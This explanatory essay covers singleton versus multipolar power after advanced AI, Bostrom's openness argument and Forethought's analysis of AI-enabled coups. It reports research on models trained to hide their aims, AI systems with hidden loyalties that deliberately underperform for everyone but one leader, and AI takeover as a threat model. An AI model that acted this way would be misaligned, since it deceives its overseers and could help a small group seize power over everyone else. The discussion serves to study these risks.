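# Singleton or multipolar world after advanced AI, and how openness in AI development affects the odds

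## Background: the question and the ideas it rests on

The debate over singleton and multipolar outcomes concerns who will hold power once artificial intelligence far exceeds human ability. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In a multipolar outcome, several independent powers remain, and none can impose its will on all the others. Either could give many people a say in the future, or only a few. A singleton might be a democratic world republic or a dictatorship, and the powers of a multipolar world might be elected governments or a handful of companies.

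What AI developers publish may affect the odds of a singleton. A laboratory has a better chance of pulling ahead if it guards its methods, because releasing them helps its rivals keep up. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016) argued that openness makes it less likely that a singleton forms and less likely that a small group takes control of the future. He used "openness" to mean the prompt public release of source code, algorithms and scientific findings. His argument depends on how developers build AI and how quickly it might improve.

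### What AI progress draws on

Nearly all of today's leading AI systems come from deep learning. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) explained that researchers using this method design an architecture that can turn into many different algorithms depending on the data they feed it, instead of hand-coding a new algorithm for each problem. During training, the model works through a very large number of examples, and after each batch a procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside it to improve its next answers. These numbers are the model's weights, which The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes as "the numbers that store what it learned". The mid-sized model in that news story has 27 billion weights.

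An AI developer needs algorithms (the architecture and the training procedure), data, and compute, which is the hardware and the operations it performs. Developers use compute for the main training run, for the many smaller experiments that show which ideas work, and for running the finished model for its users. Training produces the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without knowing how its developers trained it.

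These ingredients differ in how easily they spread. Bostrom points out that software and knowledge of algorithms are non-rival goods: one person's use of them leaves just as much for everyone else, and another copy costs almost nothing. The same is true of a file of weights. A chip, by contrast, does one job at a time, and somebody has to buy it and pay for its electricity. A laboratory that publishes everything it knows therefore shares its ideas but not its computing power. Data is as easy to copy as code, but its owners may not share it. When Bostrom wrote, many important data sets were proprietary and many others were public.

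Both ideas and machines have contributed a great deal to recent progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gathers estimates of how much:

- The compute behind notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010.
- Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to roughly a third each year.
- Improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools or to reason for longer before it answers, add perhaps another factor of three a year, on an informal estimate by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

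Multiplying the first two factors gives the growth of "effective training compute", the raw compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with no new algorithms. This growth is more than tenfold a year, and including the third factor brings the total above thirtyfold. OpenAI's GPT-4 had between 100,000 and a million times the effective training compute of GPT-2, which came out about four years earlier and could barely write coherent text. The estimates are loose. For the growth of training compute between 2022 and 2024 alone, the 90 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year.

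### The intelligence explosion

One input missing from that list is the labour of the people who find better algorithms and run experiments. If AI systems can do this work, AI progress becomes a feedback loop. AISI's *Technical primer*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in November 2026, describes how AI systems take on more of the research as they improve, and the research in turn yields better systems. The institute uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only when this loop runs without human intervention. An intelligence explosion is the rapid growth in capability that would result if AI systems improved the inputs to AI development fast enough, and it could begin while people were still involved.

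Such growth could be sudden because AI's contribution to research can grow quickly while it is still too small to affect the total much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of human beings. To use invented numbers, if AI does 1 percent of the world's research and grows tenfold a year while human effort stays level, the total rises by 9 percent in the first year and over 80 percent in the second, then more than quintuples in the third, even though AI's growth rate has not changed. The paper concludes that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, with the largest gains in fields such as mathematics and computer science and smaller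 ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development.

The weak point is the assumption that progress is limited by a shortage of research labour. An automated researcher that has to wait for chips to test its ideas adds little, however clever it is. The leaders of the AI Security Institute raised this themselves in a letter to the British prime minister on 30 November 2026. Inc. Russia reports that they said progress could be slowed by shortages of compute and new training data, and by models' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. These limits matter for the distribution of power because a six-month head start, which means little in an industry where products improve slowly, could give the leader a great advantage during an intelligence explosion.

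By late 2026, part of the loop in which AI helps build better AI is running. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in November, as "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The company estimates that its AI agents succeeded at 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23 percent in March. OpenAI conceded in the report covered by Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) that part of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers hand over. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the independent evaluator METR found that benchmark scores at Anthropic had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and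 attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Original ideas still come mostly from people. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) had recent models look for a training technique to match one that human researchers had invented, and the best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain.

### The control problem and the political problem

Bostrom divides the long-term difficulties of very advanced AI into two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems so that they do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to reach a situation in which the people or institutions that such systems empower use them for the common good.

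The control problem arises because developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. They train it until it does well on examples and tests, but it may still act in ways they did not want when it meets something new or works without supervision. The political problem would remain even if engineers solved the control problem, because a dictator with perfectly obedient AI would still be a severe threat to everybody else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists "human takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence" as a separate danger. This contradicts a common view among people who expect superintelligence, that AI will solve the remaining problems once developers can make it do what they intend.

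Whether power ends up in one place or several is mainly a political question, but it is connected to the problem of controlling AI. If nobody can control the most capable AI system, that system might be the single agency at the top of the world order. The number of competitors in the race also affects how much time each can spend making its AI safe without falling behind.

### Where the question comes from

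The idea of a singleton is older than the current wave of AI. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) wrote up informal remarks he had published in 2002. He took the word from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. He thought AI might produce a singleton, but so might a decisive lead in molecular nanotechnology, or gradual political integration of the kind that has led from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international organisations. He considered it more likely than not that intelligent life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. The note does not discuss whether scientists should publish their work.

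Nine years later, Bostrom made AI his central subject in *Superintelligence* (2014). One chapter covers "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Others cover the control problem and multipolar scenarios. The publisher's summary explains the premise by comparing humans with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Humanity's fate could come to depend on a machine superintelligence in the same way.

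On 11 December 2015, a group of researchers and investors announced OpenAI, a non-profit with a billion dollars in pledges. OpenAI declared that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Elon Musk, one of its two chairmen, gave a strategic reason for this. He said, in a remark that Bostrom quotes, that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". OpenAI had in effect adopted a theory about how to prevent the concentration of power. To Bostrom's knowledge, no academic work at that time had directly examined whether openness in AI development was desirable.

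OpenAI's promise was less of a departure from existing practice than it sounded, and differed mostly in its stated motive. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the source code, and all four companies had released free software for building machine-learning systems. The companies were this open mainly because good researchers wanted to make a name for themselves, and a company that forbade them to publish would have had trouble hiring them. Reporting on OpenAI's launch, Fortune (2015) observed that the field often shared its work in research papers but was ultimately guided by commercial interests.

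Bostrom was therefore asking what would happen if a fairly open field became somewhat more open. The leading American companies now keep much more of their work secret. When METR examined Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions partly on commercial grounds and partly on safety grounds, since the details might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. In 2015, by contrast, OpenAI had presented sharing as the way to keep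 AI safe and its benefits widespread.

Bostrom released his analysis in 2016 as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He thanked DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, among others, for comments. The peer-reviewed version, *Strategic implications of openness in AI development* (Bostrom, 2017), appeared in the journal *Global Policy* the next February. He tentatively concluded that greater openness would probably tighten the race to develop advanced AI, making it less likely that a small group would monopolise the benefits or that a singleton would form. He also thought openness might strengthen the status quo powers (the governments, companies and wealthy groups that hold power before the transition) if hardware is the main constraint on progress, and weaken them if software is.

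## Singleton and multipolar order: definitions and hard cases

Judging whether openness makes a singleton less likely requires a definition of "singleton." Many writers on AI use the word for a single all-powerful machine. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), for example, contrasts a future in which one AI "controls everything" with a rough equilibrium among many. Bostrom's concept is much broader and includes some arrangements that have no ruler.

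### Bostrom's definition and examples

According to Bostrom, the single agency at the top of a singleton has two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Both powers are abilities, so an agency that could tax the whole world but chooses not to still has the second power.

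All singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what is best for itself, given what the others are doing, and everyone ends up worse off than if they had acted together. In an arms race, two states may both prefer to spend nothing on weapons, but neither dares to stop while the other might continue. An agency above them could order both to disarm and check that they had done so. Bostrom groups very different regimes under one name because he thinks a species with this ability may develop very differently from one without it.

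A singleton could be a world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine so powerful that no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Superintelligence alone would not be enough because, as *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) points out, a power that has it may still not gain a large enough advantage over the others.

A singleton could also arise through agreement on values. If all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures accepted fundamentally the same values, Bostrom would count those values, together with everyone who held them, as an agency in a broad sense. But the shared values would have to favour the same outcomes. Cultures that each valued their own survival above all else would still fight over land, even though they would describe their values in the same words.

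Bostrom's last example is a moral code that enforces itself by telling its followers to treat one another better than outsiders. Joining brings little benefit while the code has few followers. As more people join, outsiders lose more by staying out, until it is in their own interest to adopt the code and it spreads to everyone. Followers must be able to monitor each other, because otherwise people could get the better treatment by only pretending to obey. Suppose obeying the code makes a person 2 units worse off, and preferential treatment by the whole world makes them 10 units better off. If followers can spot every pretender, joining is worthwhile once a fifth of the world has joined. If they catch only half of the pretenders, sincere obedience is worthwhile only once two-fifths have joined, and if they catch fewer than one in five, it is never worthwhile. Bostrom adds that the code must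 be prescriptive enough to coordinate the action of world society, so a rule that followers should be polite to each other would not qualify.

In Bostrom's view, a world government is only one of many types of singleton. A world government whose provinces could secede whenever they liked would not be a singleton.

A singleton need not be monolithic. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, which contains many different people and groups with their own goals. It need not be intrusive either, since a superintelligent machine might guarantee security and a few other background conditions while going almost unnoticed. A commenter on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, imagined an AI that lets human development continue normally except where it has to block an existential catastrophe. If somebody secretly began to build a dangerous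 rival, this AI would sabotage the project or contain the result, perhaps without harming anyone. The concept doesn't guarantee such restraint, and LessWrong's *Singleton* notes that a singleton might obliterate civilisation on coming to power. How many people have a say in a singleton's decisions is a separate question.

### Multipolar and unipolar orders

In a multipolar outcome, no power can impose its will on all the others. *Superintelligence 17*, a later post for the same reading group, defines it more loosely, as a situation in which no single agent takes over the world. That definition covers both a world of near-equals and a very different one in which a single power is much stronger than the rest but has not conquered them.

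An order in which one power dominates and gets its way in most disputes, but cannot exclude rivals, is better called "unipolar" than a singleton, because it lacks the first of Bostrom's two powers. The dominant power loses its position if another country grows faster for long enough, whereas a singleton could stop that growth.

Writers on AI do not always distinguish "unipolar" from "singleton". The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call an outcome unipolar when a single superintelligence shapes the future after defeating its potential rivals, and such an outcome is a singleton or something very close to one. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* uses "unipolar" for a nation that gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the course of the future. In both works, a unipolar outcome is much more extreme than American or Chinese predominance.

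The two works also disagree about what the poles are. In the second they are nations, while for Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein they are AI systems that seek power for themselves. Companies could also be poles, although governments can usually overrule them. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a firm that came to dominate the economy would more likely have its assets confiscated by force than get away with stealing the world's resources. Even a company with very large revenue is not at the highest level if a government can expropriate it.

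The number of poles can therefore change even if the number of machines and organisations does not. Suppose two governments have subdued everyone else, each licenses three AI companies, and each company runs a million AI systems. If the systems obey the companies and the companies obey the governments, the world has two poles. If the companies have escaped their governments' control, it may have six. If nobody has solved the control problem, the AI systems may be the poles, and the number of poles then depends on how closely the systems work together. Counting the poles means following each chain of command up to whoever cannot be overruled.

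### Hard cases

The United States in 1946 may be the closest any state has come to being a singleton. It had developed and used the atomic bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union did not have one until 1949. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the United States had an opportunity in those years to create a singleton, and there was serious discussion of its options, including building up the arsenal and then threatening to use it.

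The United States had no control over taxation or territory in the Soviet Union, so it did not meet Bostrom's second condition. It also did not prevent a rival from arising, but the first condition concerns what an agency is able to do, and people still argue about whether the United States could have prevented it. One commenter on *Superintelligence 7* thought it could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its few bombs and building more while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its army and territory and most of its manufacturing capacity, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it and might have led it to overrun the rest of Europe. The second view seems stronger, given how few bombs the United States had.

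The United States might not have been willing to use even an arsenal large enough for victory. A commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* guesses that killing millions of people without a claim of self-defence would have been politically unacceptable, and concludes that what counts as a decisive strategic advantage depends partly on its holder's values. Bostrom's definition does not settle whether an agency is "able" to do something that its own citizens would never allow. In any case, the United States could not solve the coordination problem it faced, so the order of 1946 was at most unipolar. Its Baruch Plan of that year would have put nuclear technology under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

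A world state might govern every person on Earth, but Bostrom says that it would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach, because they could attack it or outgrow it. If the colonies were so far away that neither side could ever affect the other, each could be a singleton in its own region. Most colonies would lie between these extremes. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, and more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. A government that waits over eight years for a reply from such a distance cannot run a colony's daily affairs, but the colony's weapons might one day threaten it. A world state could also be a singleton for centuries and lose that status when its first colony won independence.

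A treaty that effectively polices only advanced AI raises a different difficulty. Suppose all the major states sign it and nobody trains a system above the agreed limit. The treaty solves one global coordination problem but does not govern taxes or borders. If the members enforce it with their own armies, they remain the highest-level decision-makers, and enough of them could end it by changing their minds. *Paths to singleton* describes this kind of joint policing, in which independent agents punish those who seize resources by force but remain separate powers. The members might instead create an enforcement body strong enough to defeat all of them together. That body would be able to levy taxes and redraw borders even if its charter forbade it, so it would meet both of Bostrom's conditions even though it governed only advanced AI.

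*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) counts international treaties among the causes of a multipolar scenario, since they could halt AI agents' progress before any agent gains a decisive strategic advantage. This classification fits a treaty that the members enforce themselves, but not one with an all-powerful enforcer.

It is unclear how much a singleton would have to govern. A participant in the *Superintelligence 7* discussion argued that an agency that could only hold evolutionary selection pressures in check would still serve the original purpose of the concept. Christiano replied that a singleton so limited would not be very important, and that he was not even sure what it would mean. Bostrom's wording gives Christiano some support because it refers to "major features" of the domain and to global coordination problems in general, but it does not specify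 how many features or problems are enough.

Two superpowers in stable deterrence do not form a singleton, even if they keep the peace for a thousand years. Each can destroy the other, so neither can remove the threat to its own existence, and each controls taxation and territory only in its own part of the world. It is harder to say how closely they could cooperate before they counted as one agency. If they limit their own weapons and jointly prevent other countries from acquiring any, they solve some global coordination problems. The EA Forum's entry on the term requires humanity to behave "roughly like a coherent agent", and "roughly" allows many degrees of unity. *Paths to singleton* describes how two AI systems might become one agency. The weaker one surrenders on terms instead of fighting to the end. If the weaker system holds 30 percent of their combined resources, the stronger one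 might change its own goals so that it wants to spend up to 30 percent on what the weaker one values, which would leave only one set of goals.

Whether many AI systems copied from one model form a singleton depends on what counts as a single agency. Two rival companies can already use the same model and remain separate, because each copy works on the instructions it receives. Copies that acted independently of any owner might count as a single agency. *Paths to singleton* assumes that agents with the same goals will coordinate well enough to be treated as one agent. This assumption is most plausible if all the copies want the world to be a certain way. If each copy wants to preserve itself, each has the same reason to fight the others. Copies may also become less alike as they gain different experiences.

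Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, examined this possibility for software that closely emulates human brains. He expected the copies to diverge, but argued that evolutionary pressures would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups might make global coordination problems easier to solve, but might also pose a greater risk of overriding human values. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson treated this as an auxiliary to the better-known argument for rule by a single powerful mind. A superorganism would be a singleton only if it gained supremacy over everybody else. Two superorganisms copied from different originals could be rivals, much like two superpowers.

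### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is the claim that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He leans towards it but calls it an open question and gives no probability. Hanson is perhaps the loudest proponent of the opposite view, according to *Superintelligence 17*.

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), a critique of the singleton hypothesis, says that the argument for it rests on two assumptions. One is that an AI could modify its own processes and add hardware so effectively that it set off an intelligence explosion. The essay describes the result as "at least one" agent of enormous scale, which does not by itself imply only one. Several of Bostrom's own grounds for the hypothesis do not depend on a sudden jump in technology.

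The first of these is the historical trend towards larger political units, which he extrapolates to a singleton. However, recent steps, such as regional alliances and international organisations, differ from early ones. A city-state that became part of a kingdom lost the power to make its own highest-level decisions. The members of an alliance keep that power and can leave, as Britain left the European Union in 2020. The number of states has also risen since the Second World War. The United Nations has grown from 51 founding members to 193, largely because the colonial empires, and later the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, broke up.

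Even if political units keep growing, they may not merge into one. Fear of outside enemies has often pushed people to unite, and it could keep doing so until only two blocs were left. The last merger would be different because each bloc would have to join, or conquer, the enemy that had held it together. If both had nuclear weapons, conquest might destroy the winner too. A trend towards larger units is therefore decent evidence that there will be fewer independent powers, but much weaker evidence that only one will remain.

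Bostrom next argues that technology could help a central authority find and stop challengers, through better surveillance (including reliable lie detection), mind control, faster communication and AI. An emperor who relied on messengers on horseback might learn of a revolt weeks after it began, whereas a government with cameras everywhere and AI to interpret the pictures might prevent it. But Bostrom adds that wider use of cryptography could make it harder to form a singleton that depends on strong central control.

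A more serious problem for this argument is that several governments could own the same tools. If each used them to protect itself from revolt, the result might be a multipolar world more rigid than today's, with a handful of regimes that nobody could overthrow. Surveillance makes a singleton easier to maintain, but it does not give independent powers a reason to submit to one.

*Paths to singleton* distinguishes three possibilities: a singleton may be infeasible or require too many resources, forming one may be so easy that it happens without anybody trying, or it may be feasible only with extraordinary effort. Bostrom's technological argument counts mainly against the first. If a singleton takes great effort, foresight could either produce one or prevent it, since those who see the opportunity may invest heavily in seizing control or in stopping others from doing so.

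Bostrom suggests that support for a singleton could grow gradually if arms races and other coordination problems became more pressing and only a singleton could solve them. A catastrophe could speed this up. The League of Nations and the United Nations, the two most ambitious attempts so far at a limited form of world government, both grew directly out of world wars.

Yet both show how much independence states insist on keeping, even after a disaster. The founders of the United Nations gave five countries a permanent veto in the Security Council, so it cannot take enforcement action against any of them without that country's consent. These powers wanted coordination but would not accept an agency that could overrule them. Creating such an agency is a coordination problem, because every state would like the others to accept restraint while it keeps its own freedom. Bostrom allows that people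 might resist a singleton, and might be right to, if the costs and risks of creating one outweighed the benefits. His argument from demand is strongest where states fear some danger more than they fear one another.

A different objection is that the hypothesis cannot be true because no agency could have the first power in Bostrom's definition, the ability to prevent all threats to itself. Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) defines a universal inevitable threat as one that would eliminate any possible agency no matter what the agency did, though the agency might delay it. One candidate is the heat death of the universe, a state of maximum entropy in which information processing is impossible. Another is false vacuum decay, in which a bubble of lower-energy vacuum would spread at the speed of light and might destroy every agency in its path. If even one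 such threat exists, no agency can have the first power.

The objection succeeds against Bostrom's literal wording, "any threats", but a small change to the definition answers it. Limiting the first condition to threats from other agents would exclude every universal inevitable threat. Technically Exists observes that no agency could bring about such a threat, because an agency with that choice could also refrain. The heat death of the universe, for example, would end a singleton's existence without giving its supremacy to anyone else. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* also considers only threats from other agents when it defines decisive strategic advantage as having effective countermeasures against all possible moves by one's opponents.

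The change leaves open how long a singleton must last. Bostrom says only that a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge. *Paths to singleton* treats singletons as always stable and multipolar worlds as able to turn into singletons.

If that is right, even a small chance of a singleton adds up over a long time. Suppose that a multipolar world has a 1 percent chance of becoming a singleton in any given century, and that no singleton ever falls. The probability that one has formed is then 63 percent after 10,000 years and over 99 percent after 50,000. Because the hypothesis doesn't specify when a singleton will form, it is almost certainly true on these assumptions, unless humanity dies out first.

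If singletons can collapse, with a 4 percent chance per century, one would still almost certainly form at some point, but a singleton would exist only about a fifth of the time in the long run. The chance of one forming might also shrink over time as independent powers become better at defending themselves, or as colonies move beyond the reach of any central authority. If that chance started at 1 percent per century and halved every century, the probability that a singleton would ever form would be only about 2 percent.

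## Capture by a small group, and why it differs from a singleton

Bostrom remarks that a person could oppose a small group capturing the future and still want a singleton, since a singleton can give many people a say or only a few. The same is true of a multipolar outcome, and the table gives an example of each combination.

| | Broad control | Narrow control |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | A democratic world federation | A world dictatorship |
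| Multipolar outcome | Several democracies | Several autocracies, each governed through AI that obeys its ruler |

In small-group capture, a few people or one organisation monopolise the benefits of advanced AI and decide how the future goes. This can happen without a singleton. If ten autocrats each governed a tenth of the world, none could impose his will on the other nine, but ten people would still decide what happens to the other eight billion.

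Control ranges from broad to narrow, and a world federation in which only property owners could vote would fall somewhere in between. The definition of capture also combines benefits and control, which don't always go together. For example, a dictator could pay everybody a generous income, or a democracy could let a few shareholders keep nearly all the profits from AI.

Someone who fears capture but wants a singleton would most prefer a democratic world federation. But a singleton could also be a world dictatorship, so making one more likely is not necessarily good by their values. Suppose, for illustration, that they value the federation at 100, several democracies at 60, several autocracies at 20 and a world dictatorship at 0. If a multipolar world is equally likely to be democratic or autocratic, its average value is 40. A singleton then has a higher average value only if its chance of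 being democratic is above 40 percent. Bostrom does not say how bad capture would be, because that depends on one's values and on whose preferences would prevail.

### Why rulers have needed other people

A ruler depends on soldiers to follow orders, officials to collect taxes, and enough other people to keep working for the country to function. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from this dependence, which they argue spreads power through society even under a dictator. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that the supporters who run a dictatorship can also abandon or overthrow the dictator.

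Soldiers who have seized power still depend on the rest of the population. In episode 46 of AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety, Davidson describes a coup in Ghana after which widespread discontent led the new rulers to hand power back to a more democratic government.

There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have one. Their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. Davidson thinks these countries are more vulnerable to an "executive coup", in which a head of state gradually removes the checks on his power, and he considers Venezuela the best example. Even such a leader has to offer his supporters a justification they can accept, which limits how openly he can grab power.

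A government that relies on taxing its citizens has a reason to keep them prosperous. Countries that rely on oil or minerals often have less accountable governments, and Forethought suggests that revenue from taxing AI companies could also make governments less accountable.

Refusing to cooperate with a ruler works only if the ruler cannot replace the people who refuse. If 30 percent of officials resign over an order, a government today has to find and train replacements. A government with AI systems that can do the same jobs would lose very little. The argument therefore concerns AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025, when the report came out. Such AI would outperform the best human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion and weapons research, and would control robots that could replace soldiers and manual workers.

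### Three risk factors

Forethought's first risk factor is an AI workforce that is loyal only to the leader of an institution. A leader would not need to create one secretly, because leaders have legitimate authority and it can sound reasonable for them to demand that AI systems follow their instructions. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief could argue that military AI should obey him, just as existing weapons work for their operators whether or not the order is legal. Davidson thinks an army of robots that obeyed only the president would violate the spirit of the United States Constitution, but he is not confident that the text forbids it. In a war or another emergency, a government might also introduce such systems before settling what they should do when the president's orders conflict with the law.

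Hidden loyalties are a separate danger. An AI system might appear to serve the army or the government while secretly working for someone else. Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the most likely to create such systems, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign government might also try. If AI systems do most of the work of building the next generation, they could pass on a hidden loyalty to it.

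Researchers have trained models to conceal their aims until they had a chance to act on them, which is evidence that an AI could hide a loyalty to a small group. In 2025, Forethought judged that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that it would have been hard to build it into a prominent model in secret. Future AI may be better at both hiding loyalties and detecting them. The danger would be greatest if one company were so far ahead that no outside auditor could check its systems.

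The last risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest AI. It could arise because fewer organisations can compete, or because fewer people inside the leading organisation can use its best systems. When Forethought published its report, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the ranking on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The number of competitors could fall further if costs rise, if an intelligence explosion lets the leader pull away, or if a government merges its country's projects into one.

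Some of the pressure to concentrate power inside a company comes from safety precautions. A developer whose system can find weaknesses in important computer networks has good reason to withhold it from the public, and perhaps from most of its own staff. But a chief executive might demand an exemption on grounds of productivity, or a head of state on grounds of national security. Researchers now need access to strong models for their work, but they would lose that reason for access if AI replaced them. This had not happened by late 2026, when most original ideas still came from people.

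The risk factors reinforce each other. A leader with exclusive access to the best AI could create loyal systems more easily, and others would have more trouble detecting them. An AI system secretly loyal to one person could also work at full strength for that person and deliberately do worse for everybody else.

Davidson thinks that openly loyal systems throughout the army and government could be enough for a head of state to stage a coup. He is much less sure about exclusive access alone, because a leader with brilliant advice still needs a way to enforce his decisions. Open loyalty is also more worrying because it requires only a political victory over whoever objects, not a secret technical feat.

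### From a company to a state to the world

A person who controls a company needs something more to control a state, and something more again to control the world.

Chief executives already have great power over their companies, and Davidson sees few effective checks on those who run the leading AI developers. But they still depend on their employees, and if a company told its staff to keep quiet about a planned coup, someone would soon leak it to the press. One person could capture the company completely only if AI could do the work of the employees who might object or talk to outsiders.

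To capture the state, the company must extend its control into the armed forces and the government, or acquire forces of its own that the state cannot defeat. Otherwise the government could confiscate its assets. Davidson could not think of any arms manufacturer that had used its own products to take over a country. Such a company would have needed soldiers to operate the weapons, and the cooperation of the army's other suppliers. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI developer might have no rival suppliers.

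The company would still face serious technical obstacles. It could not be sure a hidden loyalty would stay hidden, because somebody might invent a better test five years later and apply it to a stored copy of the model. An automated army would also be much more complicated than a set of identical robot soldiers. Davidson expects hundreds of different AI systems to run different kinds of equipment, while military contractors review the designs and the army looks for foreign sabotage. He says one company may find it impossible to keep control of all this in secret.

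A head of state can avoid most of these difficulties because he already commands the armed forces and can act in the open. He needs enough political support to introduce AI systems loyal to him over the objections of legislators, judges and officials. Davidson thinks the danger is greatest in countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, whose leaders have completed perhaps half of the process.

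The new dictator can rule the world only if the captured country can also dominate every other country. Forethought considers this possible if AI develops very rapidly in one place, and the next section examines whether a lead could become that large. Without such a lead, the dictator controls only one of several powers. If the same thing happened in several countries, the result would be multiple AI-run autocracies and no singleton.

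A coup might nevertheless make a singleton more likely, because it could change what a leading country wants. Davidson doubts that the United States as it is now would use a lead in AI to dominate everyone else. Many groups share power there, and some of them value democracy, trade and friendly relations with allies. American companies would also compete to sell AI services abroad, which would keep prices down. A dictator could force them all to charge the highest price foreigners would pay, and could ignore other countries' interests, so the same lead might be enough for a dictator to dominate the world.

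### How likely it is

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 percent, but called the figure "very made up". He gave about the same probability to a takeover by AI systems themselves. He thought concentrated control over very powerful AI was fairly likely, but two further steps were not. An executive would have to be willing to do something as egregious as building in a secret loyalty, and the plan would have to work. A 40 percent chance for each step gives a 16 percent chance of both, which he treated as roughly the same as his 10 percent estimate.

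Davidson wondered whether the number should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or the government. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed is 19 percent. The result also depends heavily on the assumed probabilities. If a coup requires two steps, a 25 percent chance for each gives about 6 percent overall, while a 60 percent chance for each gives 36 percent.

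These estimates are based on judgement rather than measurement. There has never been an AI-enabled coup, and past coups are a limited guide because they relied on human soldiers. Simple precautions, such as checking military AI for hidden loyalties, make sense whether the chance of a coup is 2 percent or 20. The uncertainty matters more for decisions with serious trade-offs. Merging all AI projects into one, for example, might reduce the danger from a reckless race but increase the danger of a coup, and nobody can weigh the two without some idea of how likely each is.

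### Objections to the mechanism

Many people would try to stop a coup, and some of them would have AI of their own. Davidson agrees that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everybody had access to similar capabilities, but he argues that this balance can fail. Rivals with much weaker systems may be unable to resist, and when loyalty to the leader is open and arguably legal, those who resist may be breaking the law. Even with excellent AI advisers, a legislature also cannot install its preferred software on robots that belong to the executive.

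Resistance from foreign states would make it harder for a group that has captured one state to go on to rule the world, but it is unlikely to prevent the capture itself. Other states have strong reasons to resist a bid for world rule, and nuclear weapons would help them do so. They have much less reason to risk a war over how another country is governed.

As another safeguard, developers could train the AI to obey the law and refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. Forethought recommends this, and it would restore something like human soldiers' reluctance to follow criminal orders. But somebody has to decide what the AI does when the law is unclear or when two authorities both claim to be acting legally. Training it to follow the intentions of the people who wrote its rules would give those people too much power. If it always deferred to a committee or a supreme court, that body could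 stage a coup. If it interpreted the rules for itself, someone might find an unforeseen loophole. Some dangerous actions, such as building in a hidden loyalty, may not even be illegal.

Filan had the opposite worry, that perfectly law-abiding AI could make a state too stable. The United States, for example, exists because some British colonies broke the law and declared independence. Davidson agreed and added that automating an army settles in advance whom it will support in a constitutional crisis. He suggested that AI might predict how the highest court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith, so that it would at least not obey judges who were plotting a coup. Law-following AI would probably defend well against crude attempts to seize power, but less well against leaders who change the law first.

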